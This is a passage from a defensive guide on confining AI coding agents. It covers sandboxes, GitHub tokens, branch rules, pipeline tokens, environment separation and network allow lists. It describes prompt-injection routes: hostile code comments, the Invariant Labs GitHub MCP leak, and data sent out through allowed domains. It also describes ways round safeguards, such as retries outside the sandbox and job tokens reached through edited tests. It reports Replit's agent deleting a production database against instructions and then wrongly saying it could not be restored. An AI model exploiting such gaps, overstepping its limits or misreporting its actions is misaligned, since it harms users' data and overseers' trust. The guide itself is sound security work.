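To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that P′ permits and P refuses. Suppose a hostile code comment leads the model to add the payments folder to the policy. The solver finds that the agent could now read a file there, so the change needs approval. A change that restricts the agent to a single test file does not need approval. A deceived model can therefore propose broader permissions, but they take effect only if whoever approves expansions accepts them.

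On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in office and banking tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with no loss of ordinary work. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent approved every expansion automatically in both tests, so the results measure how well the model wrote policies and don't measure the value of the solver's check. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% even when it never changed. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so few needed a person's decision.

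The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the AgentDojo policies let agents use non-sensitive reading tools freely. The shop cannot allow that for payment code. The tools Progent checks also depend on how a company installs it. As a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, it requires no change to the agent but does not check built-in tools. Developers can cover those too by adding Progent to the harness.

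Progent attaches conditions to individual tools, so the shop would have to repeat its path condition for every tool that can read files. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, such as folders and files, or years, months and days in a calendar. A permission combines an action with a place in the tree and covers everything below that place.

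When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts those the agent holds:

Remaining = Need − Have

AC4A runs a call only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call needs. If the agent may read only repos/frontend and tries to read repos/payments/charge.js, AC4A refuses. The result is the same for a file reader, a search tool or a code browser, as long as each tool's function correctly reports which files the call will open. Because a permission always covers everything below it, the shop could not grant repos and then exclude payments. It would have to grant repos/frontend instead.

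Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions AC4A's most significant practical limitation. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will permit the February read too. A shell tool would be especially difficult because its function would have to predict which files any command might open.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two demonstrations, one with a tic-tac-toe game and one in which an agent books a flight using a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. They deliberately triggered requests that the system should block. For example, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real applications, but Sharma and Grossman ran no benchmark to measure how many attacks it stops or how much work it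 disrupts. When an agent uses a browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent is not allowed to access. Any part that nobody has mapped to a resource stays visible, so on web pages the system works as a deny list.

### Filesystem sandboxes

A sandbox applies the rule when a process tries to open a file, so the wording of the command does not matter. OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide explains that child processes such as git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits Codex sets for the commands it starts. If the shop's test command starts a JavaScript runtime that tries to load a file from the payments folder, the operating system blocks the read.

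An example Codex permission profile in OpenAI's documentation blocks access to the whole disk except the project folder and the minimal set of system files that common tools need. If the shop used this profile, commands could not read the payments folder even though no rule named it. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system's sandbox cannot enforce the chosen profile, and on Linux and Windows it rejects profiles with rules the system cannot support.

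OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile because it carries useful protections. For example, the profile for editing a project keeps the folder with Codex's settings read-only, so a command cannot rewrite the agent's own permissions. Git's folder is also read-only, and the shop would need an exception for it because committing a repair writes to that folder.

Limits on a process do not apply when someone later runs the files it wrote. A sandboxed command could add a line to a build script that a developer then runs with full access. OpenAI therefore advises treating write access to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive. The shop's list helps because it lets the agent edit only source and test files, but a developer who runs the repaired tests on a laptop still runs the agent's code outside the sandbox.

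Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic explains that, when on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in tools for reading and editing files. Those tools run inside Claude Code's own process and follow its permission rules, so a sandbox entry that blocks access to the payments folder does not stop the built-in tool from reading it. The shop can block both routes with a permission rule that denies reading the folder, because Claude Code also applies such rules when it builds the sandbox. In Codex, the sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands.

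In both products, MCP servers run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) also run there, with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. The payments folder must then be outside the container as well.

Two of Claude Code's defaults could undo the shop's rule. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside the sandbox if the retry is approved, and an allow rule that matches the command approves it without a prompt. The shop's list allows the test command, so a test that tried to read the payments folder would fail inside the sandbox and could then succeed outside it.

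Administrators should change both defaults in the managed settings. Turning off the second attempt there also makes Claude Code ignore any settings in a repository's files that would loosen the sandbox. Otherwise, someone who can change the repository may be able to weaken the limits on the agent that works in it. Network limits are needed as well as file limits, because without them a hijacked agent could send out whatever it can still read.

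### The service that owns the repository

The code-hosting service checks every request for the original payments repository, whichever tool or script sends it. If the agent's account has no access, the agent cannot use that account to fetch the code. The rule still applies if the company changes the model, the harness or the build machine. Only the repository's administrators can change the rule, so the agent's account must not have administrator rights.

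The service cannot protect the copy of the payment code on the build machine, and it will accept a developer's token if the agent finds one there. The simplest solution is to delete the copy and keep other people's credentials off the machine. Then, even if the other three checks fail, the agent will find no payment code on the machine and no credential that could fetch it.

### When a program must read what the agent may not

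Deleting the copy is not always possible. Suppose one front-end test has to start the payments service on the same machine. The agent then starts a test runner that must read code the agent itself must not see.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, had this problem with a physics program. The compiler needed files containing unpublished or licensed models, and the coding agent had to build the program without reading them. Roy listed fifteen ways in which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, then worked out which controls covered each one in that installation of Claude Code:

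| Control | Ways covered |
|---|---|
| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox alone | 7 |
| The permission rules alone | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The container covered none, because the protected files were inside the project folder it shared with the agent. The instruction file stated the rule exactly but did not enforce it. Roy inferred most of these results from documentation and tested only two of the fifteen ways, so the counts show gaps in coverage, not how often an attack would succeed. The reason for the gaps applies more widely. The permission rules match the text of a command or a path, and the sandbox matches a path, so neither distinguishes sending a file's contents to the compiler from sending them to the model.

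Longer lists did not solve the problem. Roy's deny list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, and the last revision added no new command names, only combinations of commands and files that earlier versions had missed.

Roy describes a better arrangement, in which a separate account owns the protected files and runs the build. The agent submits its changes and gets back a filtered result. The shop could run the payments test this way on another machine and return only whether it passed, but the agent would have less information for fixing a failure. A more detailed error message might quote the protected code, so keeping that code private depends mainly on how the result is filtered.

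### Where the shop's rules belong

For each of its bans, the shop should use the check closest to the resource, then add others where a second route remains.

| Rule | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Never read payment code | The service, by giving the account no access; the build machine, by keeping no copy; a sandbox that opens only the front-end project and necessary system files |
| Never change infrastructure | The service, by giving the account no write access |
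| Never deploy | The deployment service, by giving the agent no credential for it |
| Never read the staging password | A permission rule and the sandbox, or preferably by moving the file off the machine |
| Never change the agent's own permissions | Managed settings, with the settings files read-only in the sandbox |
| Never remove a test's checks just to make it pass | Instructions to the model, and the developer who reviews the pull request |

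### Ease of writing, precision and predictable enforcement

The shop can spend time writing exact rules because it has one agent with one job. An assistant used by thousands of people has to let each of them set permissions without learning a policy language. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for doing this and examined five commercial agents. They looked for low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. Twelve proposals aimed for low effort, eleven had formal rules and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none fully achieved all three.

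These goals conflict because somebody has to turn an intention into conditions that software can test. If users write in plain language, a model usually does the translation and may get it wrong. If they write the conditions themselves, the rules are exact but take longer to produce. The survey's classification of three systems shows the trade:

| System | Little effort for users | Formally defined rules | Deterministic enforcement |
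|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | No | Yes | Yes |
| MiniScope | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC4A | Yes | Not fully | No |

AC4A accepts requests in plain language, but Michael and Roesner do not count its enforcement as deterministic, because it relies on functions from other companies that might use a model. They assessed an August 2025 version of Progent and classed it as a system in which users write the rules. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested on the benchmarks, a model drafts the rules and a solver checks any changes. This saves users much of the work of writing rules, but someone still has to recognise when the draft permits too much.

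None of the 21 proposals came with a proof that its enforcement code is correct, so even a precise, formal rule can fail because of a programming error. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents did better on later changes but worse on the other goals. Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted users with frequent approval prompts or left decisions to an automated reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser.

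The settings did not always do what their labels suggested. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval", and its log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, a user who had given a session access to a folder could not withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but the old session still had access when the user reopened it.

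## Setting repository and branch access

The service that hosts the code checks every request, whichever tool sent it, so the shop's strictest bans belong there. If the shop uses GitHub, its administrators must decide which repositories the agent can reach, what it may do in them and which branches it may change. GitHub's permissions cover the first two, but they apply to whole repositories, so limiting branches requires separate rules.

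### Which repositories the credential reaches

GitHub accepts several kinds of credential, which differ in who owns them and how far they reach.

| Credential | Belongs to | Repositories it reaches | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | A user | Every repository the user can reach, in all their organisations | Broad scopes, such as "repo" |
| Fine-grained personal access token | A user | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation, plus read access to all public ones | Separate categories, such as code or pull requests |
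| Deploy key | A repository | That repository only | Read, or read and write |
| App installation token | An app that the company installs | Those where the company installed the app, or some of them | Separate categories |

A developer's classic token is the worst choice for the test-fixing agent because no setting on it can exclude the payments repository. The organisation's owners cannot inspect classic tokens individually, although they can block all of them.

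A fine-grained token can be limited to the front-end repository, and owners can require that they approve it before it works. But GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that the token becomes inactive if its user loses access, so the agent's nightly repairs would stop when that developer left. Fine-grained tokens also cannot call the Checks API, one of the interfaces programs use to read test results. GitHub recommends an app for long-lived integrations. GitHub (2022) gave fine-grained tokens the same permission categories as apps, so a team can try out a set of permissions with a token and then give the same permissions to an app.

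A deploy key is an SSH key for one repository, and it is read-only by default. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, a key with write access can do whatever an organisation member with admin access can do, so a branch rule that exempts administrators may not stop it. The key never expires, and it keeps working after the person who created it leaves. It works only for git commands, so the agent could not use it to open a pull request.

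A GitHub App has its own identity, separate from any user's, and its installation tokens expire after an hour. The shop can register a private app for the test-fixing agent and install it only on the front-end repository. If someone later adds permissions to the app, GitHub asks the owner of each account that installed it to approve them, and the app keeps its old permissions on that account until the owner does.

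Apps can also act for a user. GitHub then allows a request only if both the app and the user have permission, so the company gets most of the intersection rule without having to build it. An installation token depends only on the app's permissions. The nightly runs need this kind of token because they have no user. If the company also uses installation tokens for staff requests, the harness has to check who made each request, or a designer could again push code through the agent.

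A company that uses a vendor's ready-made app doesn't have to register its own, but it has to accept the permissions the vendor chose. For example, Anthropic's app for running Claude Code on GitHub used three permissions in October 2025, for code, pull requests and issues, according to its *Security* (2025) guide. The app also requested four more for planned features, including permission to edit workflow files.

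On GitLab, the shop should be careful about which group or project it scopes a token to. GitLab organizes repositories as projects inside groups, and GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* notes that a token scoped to a group also works on the group's projects. If the shop kept its three projects in one group, a token for that group would give access to the payment code.

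### What the agent may do there

A new GitHub app has no permissions. For each category of permission, the company can choose no access, read access, or write access, which includes read. Besides pull requests, five categories matter most here.

**Contents** covers the code. The agent needs write access to push a repair, as well as write access to pull requests to propose it.

**Workflows** covers the files in .github/workflows, which define the repository's automated jobs. GitHub keeps this permission separate from Contents, but it is easy to grant by accident. GitHub offers a pre-filled form for a token that can "update code and open a pull request", which is almost exactly the test-fixing agent's job. The form includes write access to workflow files, with a note to remove it if the user does not need it. The shop should remove this access, because a workflow file can give a job more authority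 than the agent has.

The **Secrets** permission covers the passwords and keys that GitHub stores for those jobs. Denying it stops the agent from replacing a secret but does little to stop the agent from reading one, because GitHub's interface never returns the stored values, even to an agent that has the permission. GitHub passes the values to jobs, so whether the agent can read a secret depends on which jobs run the agent's code.

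**Actions** covers the jobs' logs and controls. With write access, the agent could start any workflow that accepts manual requests, possibly including a deployment. Read access is much safer and would cover only the front-end logs, because the app is not installed anywhere else. But the harness already supplies the log, so the shop can leave this permission out.

**Administration** covers the repository's settings, including the branch rules. An agent with write access to it could remove its own limits.

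### Which branches the agent may change

Write access to Contents applies to every branch, including main. The token description in GitHub's pre-filled form begins "Write code and push it to main!" The main branch holds the shop's accepted code, and a bad commit there would reach every developer and perhaps the next release. The permission also lets the agent delete branches, merge pull requests and create tags, which are names for particular versions of the code. Many companies deploy whenever a new tag appears, so an agent that can create tags may be able to deploy.

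Branch rules remove some of these operations. If F is the app's grant, A(F) its authority footprint and B the set of operations that the rules forbid to the app, then

Permitted = A(F) − B

On their own, branch rules work as a deny list, and a branch that no rule covers is open to anyone with write access. The shop can turn them into an allow list with three sets of rules:

1. **The main branch.** Changes arrive only through pull requests, with an approval given after the latest push. Only the developers' team may push to the branch, and nobody is exempt.
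2. **All other branches, except those whose names begin with "test-fix/".** Nobody may create, change or delete them, apart from the developers' team.
3. **Tags.** Nobody may create, move or delete them, apart from the people who release the software.

The exemptions in the second and third sets use a bypass list, which names the people, teams or apps that a set of rules does not restrict. GitHub applies every set that matches a branch, so an exemption from one set does not carry over to the others. The older form of branch protection exempts administrators by default.

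Claerhout (2026), in *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)*, describes a workflow with write access to contents and pull requests, the same two permissions as the test-fixing agent. The workflow approves small library updates, but when it tries to merge them, GitHub refuses because merging counts as a push and the main branch accepts pushes only from listed accounts. The list can include people, teams and installed apps, but not the pipeline's built-in identity, which is none of these.

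People who see an error like this may be tempted to loosen the rules. Someone could give the workflow a token from an app on the bypass list, and any code that obtained that token could then push to the main branch. The shop intends the refusal, so the test-fixing agent's app should stay off every bypass list.

GitLab's protected branches similarly let a project's maintainers choose which roles, and on paid plans which users or groups, can push to a branch or merge into it. GitLab normally protects a new project's main branch, so a token with the Developer role can push only to other branches. To confine an agent to "test-fix/" branches, maintainers also have to protect the rest.

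### Keeping approval and merging away from the agent

The developer's review of the pull request is the only check on whether the agent's repair is good, and an agent that could approve and merge its own work would bypass it. If the shop deploys automatically from the main branch, merging would also break the ban on deployment.

GitHub does not let an account approve a pull request that it opened, but this rule does not require a person to be involved. In Claerhout's workflow, a pipeline job approves changes that another program proposed. A similar job could approve the test-fixing agent's pull requests, and the agent's token could approve a pull request from a different agent.

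Code owners can close this gap. They are the people or teams listed in a repository file as responsible for particular folders, and a branch rule can require their approval for any change there. The shop can assign the checkout page to the payments team, workflow files to the infrastructure team, and everything else to a team of front-end developers. If the teams contain only people, an approval from a program does not satisfy the rule. The payments team also sees any edit to the checkout page, where customers type their card numbers.

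This matters more now that GitHub lets its AI reviewer, Copilot, approve changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain files. Days earlier, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots. If a repository uses both features and requires only one approval, an agent's change could meet the requirement before any person has read it.

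A second model may well catch the first one's mistakes, but a hidden instruction that hijacked the first could also mislead the second. The shop can use Copilot's comments and still require a person's approval.

The shop also has to decide whether the developer who requested a repair may approve it. That developer did not write the code and can review it with fresh eyes. But only one person would then see the change before it is merged, whereas at least two see a change that a developer writes by hand. GitHub does not let requesters approve changes made by its own hosted agent, but it cannot apply that rule to the shop's app because it records only the app as the author. The shop could require two approvals on the main branch, but that would slow down everyone's work.

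### Build pipelines as a second route

Branch rules restrict the agent's own token, but the agent's code also runs in places that hold other credentials. GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, starts jobs when someone pushes code or opens a pull request. Each job gets an automatic token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which expires when the job ends. The agent can reach that token in four steps:

1. It edits a test file, as its allow list permits.
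2. It pushes the edit to a "test-fix/" branch.
3. The pipeline starts a job that downloads the branch and runs the tests.
4. The edited test runs inside the job, where it can use the job token if the job exposes it, along with any secrets the workflow passes in.

Tests normally run before review, so no person has looked at the code by the fourth step. The agent's real footprint is therefore

Footprint = A(agent's token) ∪ A(job 1) ∪ A(job 2) ∪ …

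where the union includes every job that runs code from the agent's branches. An app with perfectly chosen permissions does not help much if the test job can write to the main branch or holds a deployment key.

A workflow file can set the permissions of its job token. If the shop's test workflow grants only read access to contents, the token allows almost nothing else. If the file sets no permissions, the organisation's default applies. GitHub (2023) changed that default from read and write to read-only, but only for new enterprises and organisations and the repositories under them. A shop that joined earlier might still have the old default, so it should set the permissions in each workflow file.

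Anyone who can edit a workflow file can also raise the permissions declared in it. An agent with the Workflows permission could add a job that runs on its own branch with a writable token and the repository's secrets, without merging anything first. Withholding the permission prevents this but protects only the workflow files. If a workflow runs the project's test command, the agent can still change what that command does by editing ordinary code.

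Some jobs start with more authority than a test needs. The *pull_request_target* trigger runs a job with the authority of the repository receiving a pull request, for tasks such as adding labels. GitHub's reference *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN* explains that these jobs get a read and write token, even when the pull request comes from a stranger's copy of a public repository. That is safe as long as the job does not run the proposed code. If it downloads and tests that code, whoever opened the pull request can use the token.

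GitHub treats pull requests from Dependabot, its tool for updating libraries, much more cautiously. The jobs they trigger get a read-only token and no Actions secrets, as if the change had come from outside the repository. Because the shop's agent pushes to a branch inside the repository, GitHub doesn't apply these limits to its jobs, and the shop has to write them into its test workflow.

On GitLab, the job token has the permissions of the user who started the pipeline, but it can use fewer of GitLab's functions. If a developer restarts a failed pipeline on the agent's branch, the agent's code runs with a token based on the developer's permissions. GitLab can also limit a secret to pipelines on protected branches. This keeps the secret from the agent's jobs only if the shop leaves "test-fix/" branches unprotected.

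### Running the agent itself in a pipeline

A company can put the agent in a job of its own and give the write access to a different job. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that entered public preview in June 2026, is built this way. In one of GitHub's examples, an agent looks for breaking changes in a project's libraries and comments on what it finds:

1. A job checks that the requester has authority and cleans the input.
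2. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access to the code.
3. Another job, with no permissions at all, examines the agent's output for signs of an attack.
4. A last job, which may write to issues, posts the comment.

The agent never holds a token with write access. For the shop, the last job would take the agent's edits, push them to a "test-fix/" branch and open a pull request. A hijacked agent could still propose a bad edit, but it could not delete a branch or approve anything, because the last job carries out only the operations its author wrote. According to GitHub, this setup requires one extra job.

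The arrangement protects a company only if the company follows the design. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover write permissions that a workflow grants directly, or custom jobs that a company adds. An agent that has to read a second repository needs a personal access token, and the company has to choose that token's scope as carefully as any other's.

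### The limits on GitHub's hosted agent

GitHub also runs its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, on its own machines. The agent's built-in limits are a useful standard for the shop because GitHub had to choose settings that would suit many companies it knows nothing about.

An organisation's owners can make the agent available in all, selected or no repositories. During a task, it can reach only the repository it is working in. It can push to only one branch, which is either the branch of the pull request where someone mentioned it or a new one whose name begins with "copilot/". It cannot run git push itself, so the software around it pushes for it. The one-branch limit is stricter than the shop's rule, which lets one run of the test-fixing agent overwrite a "test-fix/" branch from an earlier run. The shop could match it by having the harness hold the token and push only to the current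 run's branch.

On GitHub, the agent opens its pull requests as drafts and cannot mark them as ready, approve them or merge them. By default, workflows do not run on its code until a user with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run, so the agent cannot use an edited test to obtain a job's token before review. Administrators can let workflows run automatically to get test results sooner, but they should check the jobs' permissions first.

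Copilot cloud agent gets none of the repository's or organisation's ordinary pipeline secrets. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes a separate store for any secrets a company chooses to give it. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author, and links to a log of the session.

GitHub also restricts what the agent reads. Only users with write access can start the agent, it never sees comments from anyone else, and GitHub removes hidden text from issues before passing them on. These filters make prompt injection harder but not impossible. If a customer's bug report contains a visible hostile instruction and a developer assigns the report to the agent, the agent may read the instruction, but the limits on repositories and branches still apply.

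### The GitHub MCP disclosure of 2025

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack on agents that used GitHub's MCP server, which offers GitHub's functions to an agent as tools. In the demonstration, the agent's token covered all of the user's repositories, public and private. An attacker put instructions in an issue on a public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there, the agent followed the instructions and published information from the private repositories in a pull request on the public one.

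The token allowed each call, and the user was authorized to make it. The attacker did not steal a token or exploit a bug in the server. An access check that looked at one call at a time would have approved both the read and the write that followed, because the harm came from combining them.

A reviewer can test for this combination. If an agent can read repository r and write to repository w in the same session, anyone who can read w may learn what is in r. The pair is safe from this kind of leak only if

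Readers(w) ⊆ Readers(r)

In the demonstration, anyone could read w, but only the user could read r. The risk also exists without a public repository. Suppose contractors can read the shop's front-end repository but not the payments repository. An agent that can read the payments code and open front-end pull requests could expose that code to the contractors, either by accident or by following instructions in a bug report.

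If the token covers only the front-end repository, r and w are the same and the condition holds. An agent that has to work in several repositories can use a different token in each session, as long as it carries no text from one session to the next.

### The shop's settings and how to test them

The tester should run each of the following tests with the agent's own token, because an administrator's token would pass most of them regardless of the settings. An expired token would also cause refusals, so the tester should first confirm that the permitted operations work. GitHub's REST API normally returns error 403 when an app lacks a permission, and includes the name of the required permission. It responds that a private repository does not exist if the app cannot see it.

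| Operation | Setting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read front-end code | App installed on this repository; Contents: write, which includes read | Download the repository. It should succeed. |
| Push a repair | Contents: write; branch rules leave "test-fix/" open | Push a harmless change to "test-fix/probe". It should succeed. |
| Open a pull request | Pull requests: write | Open one from "test-fix/probe". It should succeed. |
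| Change any other branch | Branch rules exempt only the developers' team | Push to the main branch and to a new branch called "probe". GitHub should refuse both. |
| Merge | Only the developers' team may push to the main branch | Have a developer approve the probe, then try to merge it with the agent's token. GitHub should refuse. |
| Approve | Main branch requires a code owner's approval | Approve a developer's trial pull request. It should stay blocked. |
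| Create a tag | Tag rules exempt only the release team | Push a tag that no pipeline uses. GitHub should refuse. |
| Edit workflow files | Workflows: no access | Push a changed comment in a workflow file to "test-fix/probe". GitHub should refuse. |
| Start a workflow | Actions: no access | Request a run of a harmless workflow. GitHub should refuse. |
| Manage or read secrets | Secrets: no access; test jobs receive none | List the secrets, which GitHub should refuse. Then push a test that prints the names of the job's environment variables. No company secret should appear. |
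| Write through the job token | Test workflow declares Contents: read only | In a trial job, pass the job token to a test that tries to create a branch. GitHub should refuse. |
| Change the branch rules | Administration: no access | Try to edit a rule on a spare branch. GitHub should refuse. |
| Reach the payments or infrastructure repository | App not installed there | Try to download each one. GitHub should reply that it does not exist. |

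## Separating environments and limiting network access

The repository settings limit which code the test-fixing agent can change, but not what that code can reach when it runs. An edited test could connect to a database or send a file to a website without the request going through the code-hosting service. The shop therefore also has to choose where the agent's code runs and which network addresses it can contact.

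An environment is a separate setting in which software runs. The shop has three: development, where developers write and test code; staging, where they rehearse releases; and production, where they serve customers.

### Separate accounts, data and secrets

Suppose the shop keeps three databases on one server, named shop_dev, shop_staging and shop_prod, and every program logs in with the same account and password. Before each run, the tests empty the tables so that they start from the same data. A line in a configuration file determines which database the tests use. If the agent changes that line to shop_prod while looking for the cause of a failure, the next test run deletes the customers' orders. The server allows this because the password is valid and the account has permission to delete rows.

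If each environment has its own account, the same mistake only produces an error, because the production database does not accept the development password. Let C be the set of credentials that the agent's code can reach in development, and let Env(c) be the set of environments that accept credential c. The agent can't log in to another environment if

Env(c) = {development} for every c in C

One shared password breaks this condition, whatever the databases are called.

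Separate accounts are not enough if the environments share data or secrets. If staging contains a copy of the real customer table, testing the "your order has shipped" email will send it to real customers. If staging uses production's key for the card processor, a test purchase will charge somebody's card.

Separating environments makes some work harder. Someone has to maintain three sets of accounts and secrets, and a fault that appears only with real customer data may be hard to reproduce in development. A developer with production access has to investigate those faults, or at least describe them well enough for the agent to work from invented data.

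### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but he reported on X that it deleted the application's production database anyway. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

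Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this should never be possible. The development and production databases were not separated, so the agent was changing the application while connected to the live version's data. Only an instruction in the conversation protected that data.

Masad announced that Replit had begun separating the two databases automatically and was working on staging environments. Replit was also developing a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The agent had told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Replit's restore function recovered it. After an incident like this, a person should check the backups directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

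A separate development database would have prevented this loss whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or ignored it. But it would not stop a destructive change that reaches production through a normal release. For example, an agent might write a script that deletes a table column. The script would run harmlessly on invented data in development, then delete real customer details when the company released it.

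### Deployment approval and environment secrets

A company can require a person's approval before each release. On GitHub, administrators can define environments for a repository and give each one its own rules and secrets. A release to production then works as follows:

1. A pipeline job declares that it will use the production environment.
2. GitHub checks whether the job's branch or tag may deploy there.
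3. GitHub pauses the job until one of the required reviewers approves it.
4. The job starts and receives the production secrets.

The job has no deployment password before the fourth step. This protection fails if the shop stores the password as an ordinary repository secret, because any workflow in the repository can then request it without naming the production environment, and no reviewer will see the request. The shop should move every production secret into the production environment and delete the old copies.

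Storing secrets this way also makes some mistakes harmless. If a workflow names an environment that does not exist, GitHub creates it with no rules. A job that misspells "production" therefore runs without approval, but it receives none of the production secrets.

In GitHub, the shop should allow only the main branch to deploy to production, so that code on a "test-fix/" branch can't. It should also prevent people from approving deployments they started, because otherwise the developer who merges the agent's pull request could also approve its release. Administrators can bypass these rules by default, and the shop should turn that off. It should also check its GitHub plan, because GitHub has reserved required reviewers in private repositories for enterprise customers.

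A reviewer who sees only that a deployment job is waiting will probably approve it, so the shop should show them which changes the release contains, especially any script that alters the database. Once the job is approved and starts, every program it runs can use the production secrets, so it should not run tests or install new libraries.

### Database roles, safe copies and backups

The test-fixing agent needs no production data, but an agent investigating why the shop's order pages load slowly may need to query the production database.

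That agent should have a read-only role, a database account that can retrieve rows but cannot add, change or delete them. The database server enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent writes the wrong query. The role should cover only the tables the job needs. Administrators also have to check the database's stored functions, because some run with their owner's permissions and could make changes on behalf of a read-only account. Giving the agent a replica, a second copy that the database keeps up to date, is safer still because a slow query then doesn't delay customers' orders.

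A read-only role does not keep data confidential, because an agent that can read customers' addresses can copy them into a pull request. Invented data is the best choice for testing because it contains nothing confidential to leak. When a test needs realistic patterns, the company can copy production data and replace the personal details. Each customer number has to be replaced consistently so that orders still belong to the right customer. Removing names and email addresses may not be enough, because a postcode, a birth date and a list of purchases can still identify one person. The company should replace the details before the copy leaves production, so that the originals never reach development.

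Backups limit the damage when other controls fail, but only if the agent can't delete them. An agent with administrator rights over a cloud account can usually delete both the database and the backups in that account. The shop should keep its backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. Some storage services offer a retention lock, which prevents even administrators from deleting a file before a set date.

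The time between backups determines how much data a deletion can destroy. If the shop backs up every 24 hours, it could lose almost a full day's orders. It should also practise restoring a backup, since an untested one may be incomplete.

### Codex cloud's two phases

An agent may need a secret for only part of its job. For example, a program might need a token for the company's private package registry to install the shop's libraries, but nothing needs the token after that. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs in OpenAI-managed containers, divides the work into two phases.

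| | Setup phase | Agent phase |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Codex cloud installs the specified libraries | The model works on the task and runs commands |
| Network access | Available | Off, unless the company turns it on |
| Configured secrets | Available | Removed |

Suppose the front-end code contains a hidden comment that instructs the agent to send the registry token to an outsider's website. During setup, the container has secrets and a network connection, but the model is not yet reading untrusted text. The agent reads the comment only in the second phase, when the token is gone and commands cannot reach the website. Separating the phases avoids the combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

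This arrangement leaves some weaknesses for the company to fix. Codex cloud removes the secrets configured for the environment, but a setup script might already have copied one into a file, as package managers often do with registry tokens. The script should delete such files before it finishes. Many libraries also run their own code during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available, so a malicious library could steal a token before the agent starts.

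The agent could also affect a later setup phase. If it adds a library to the project's list and the next run installs from that branch, the library's code will run with access to the secrets. The shop should therefore always take the setup script and the list of libraries from the main branch. The agent then cannot test a fix that needs a newer library until a developer has approved the update.

### Outbound allow lists

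Some jobs require network access. An agent that updates libraries, for instance, has to look up new versions. For these jobs, the company can use an outbound allow list, which names the domains the agent's commands may contact.

When Codex runs on a developer's own machine, network access and domain filtering are separate settings, and it is easy to turn on only the first:

| Network access | Domain filter | Result |
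|---|---|---|
| Off | On | No connection |
| On | Off | Unrestricted outbound access |
| On | On | Only the connections that the rules permit |

The filter also covers scripts and other programs that a command starts. A rule for "example.com" matches only that host, "*.example.com" matches only its subdomains, and "**.example.com" matches both. An allow rule for "*" permits every public host that no other rule denies. Deny rules always take precedence over allow rules, unlike in Codex's rules for file paths.

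By default, the filter also blocks addresses on the machine itself and on private networks, even when an allowed domain name points to one. Companies often protect internal databases and administration pages weakly because they assume outsiders can't reach them, but an agent inside the network can. According to OpenAI, the check reduces but does not eliminate the risk that a hostile domain will switch to a private address after passing inspection. Companies that expect such attacks should also block the traffic at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

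A domain rule controls where a request goes but not what it contains. An example profile in OpenAI's guide to Codex permissions allows all subdomains of github.com, including the one programs use to create repositories and upload files. The shop's agent has a token only for the front-end repository, but a hostile instruction could supply a token for the attacker's own account. GitHub would then accept an upload to the attacker's repository. The shop's filter would allow the upload because it goes to the same domain as legitimate requests, and encryption normally hides the rest of the request from the filter.

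Many useful sites have this problem:

| Allowed site | Why the agent needs it | How data could leave | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting service | To push a repair | An upload to someone else's repository | The harness pushes to one fixed repository |
| Public package registry | To download libraries | A new package that anyone can download | An internal copy that contains only approved libraries and accepts no uploads |
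| Public discussion site | To look up an error message | A post or comment | Saved pages, or a search tool with stored results |

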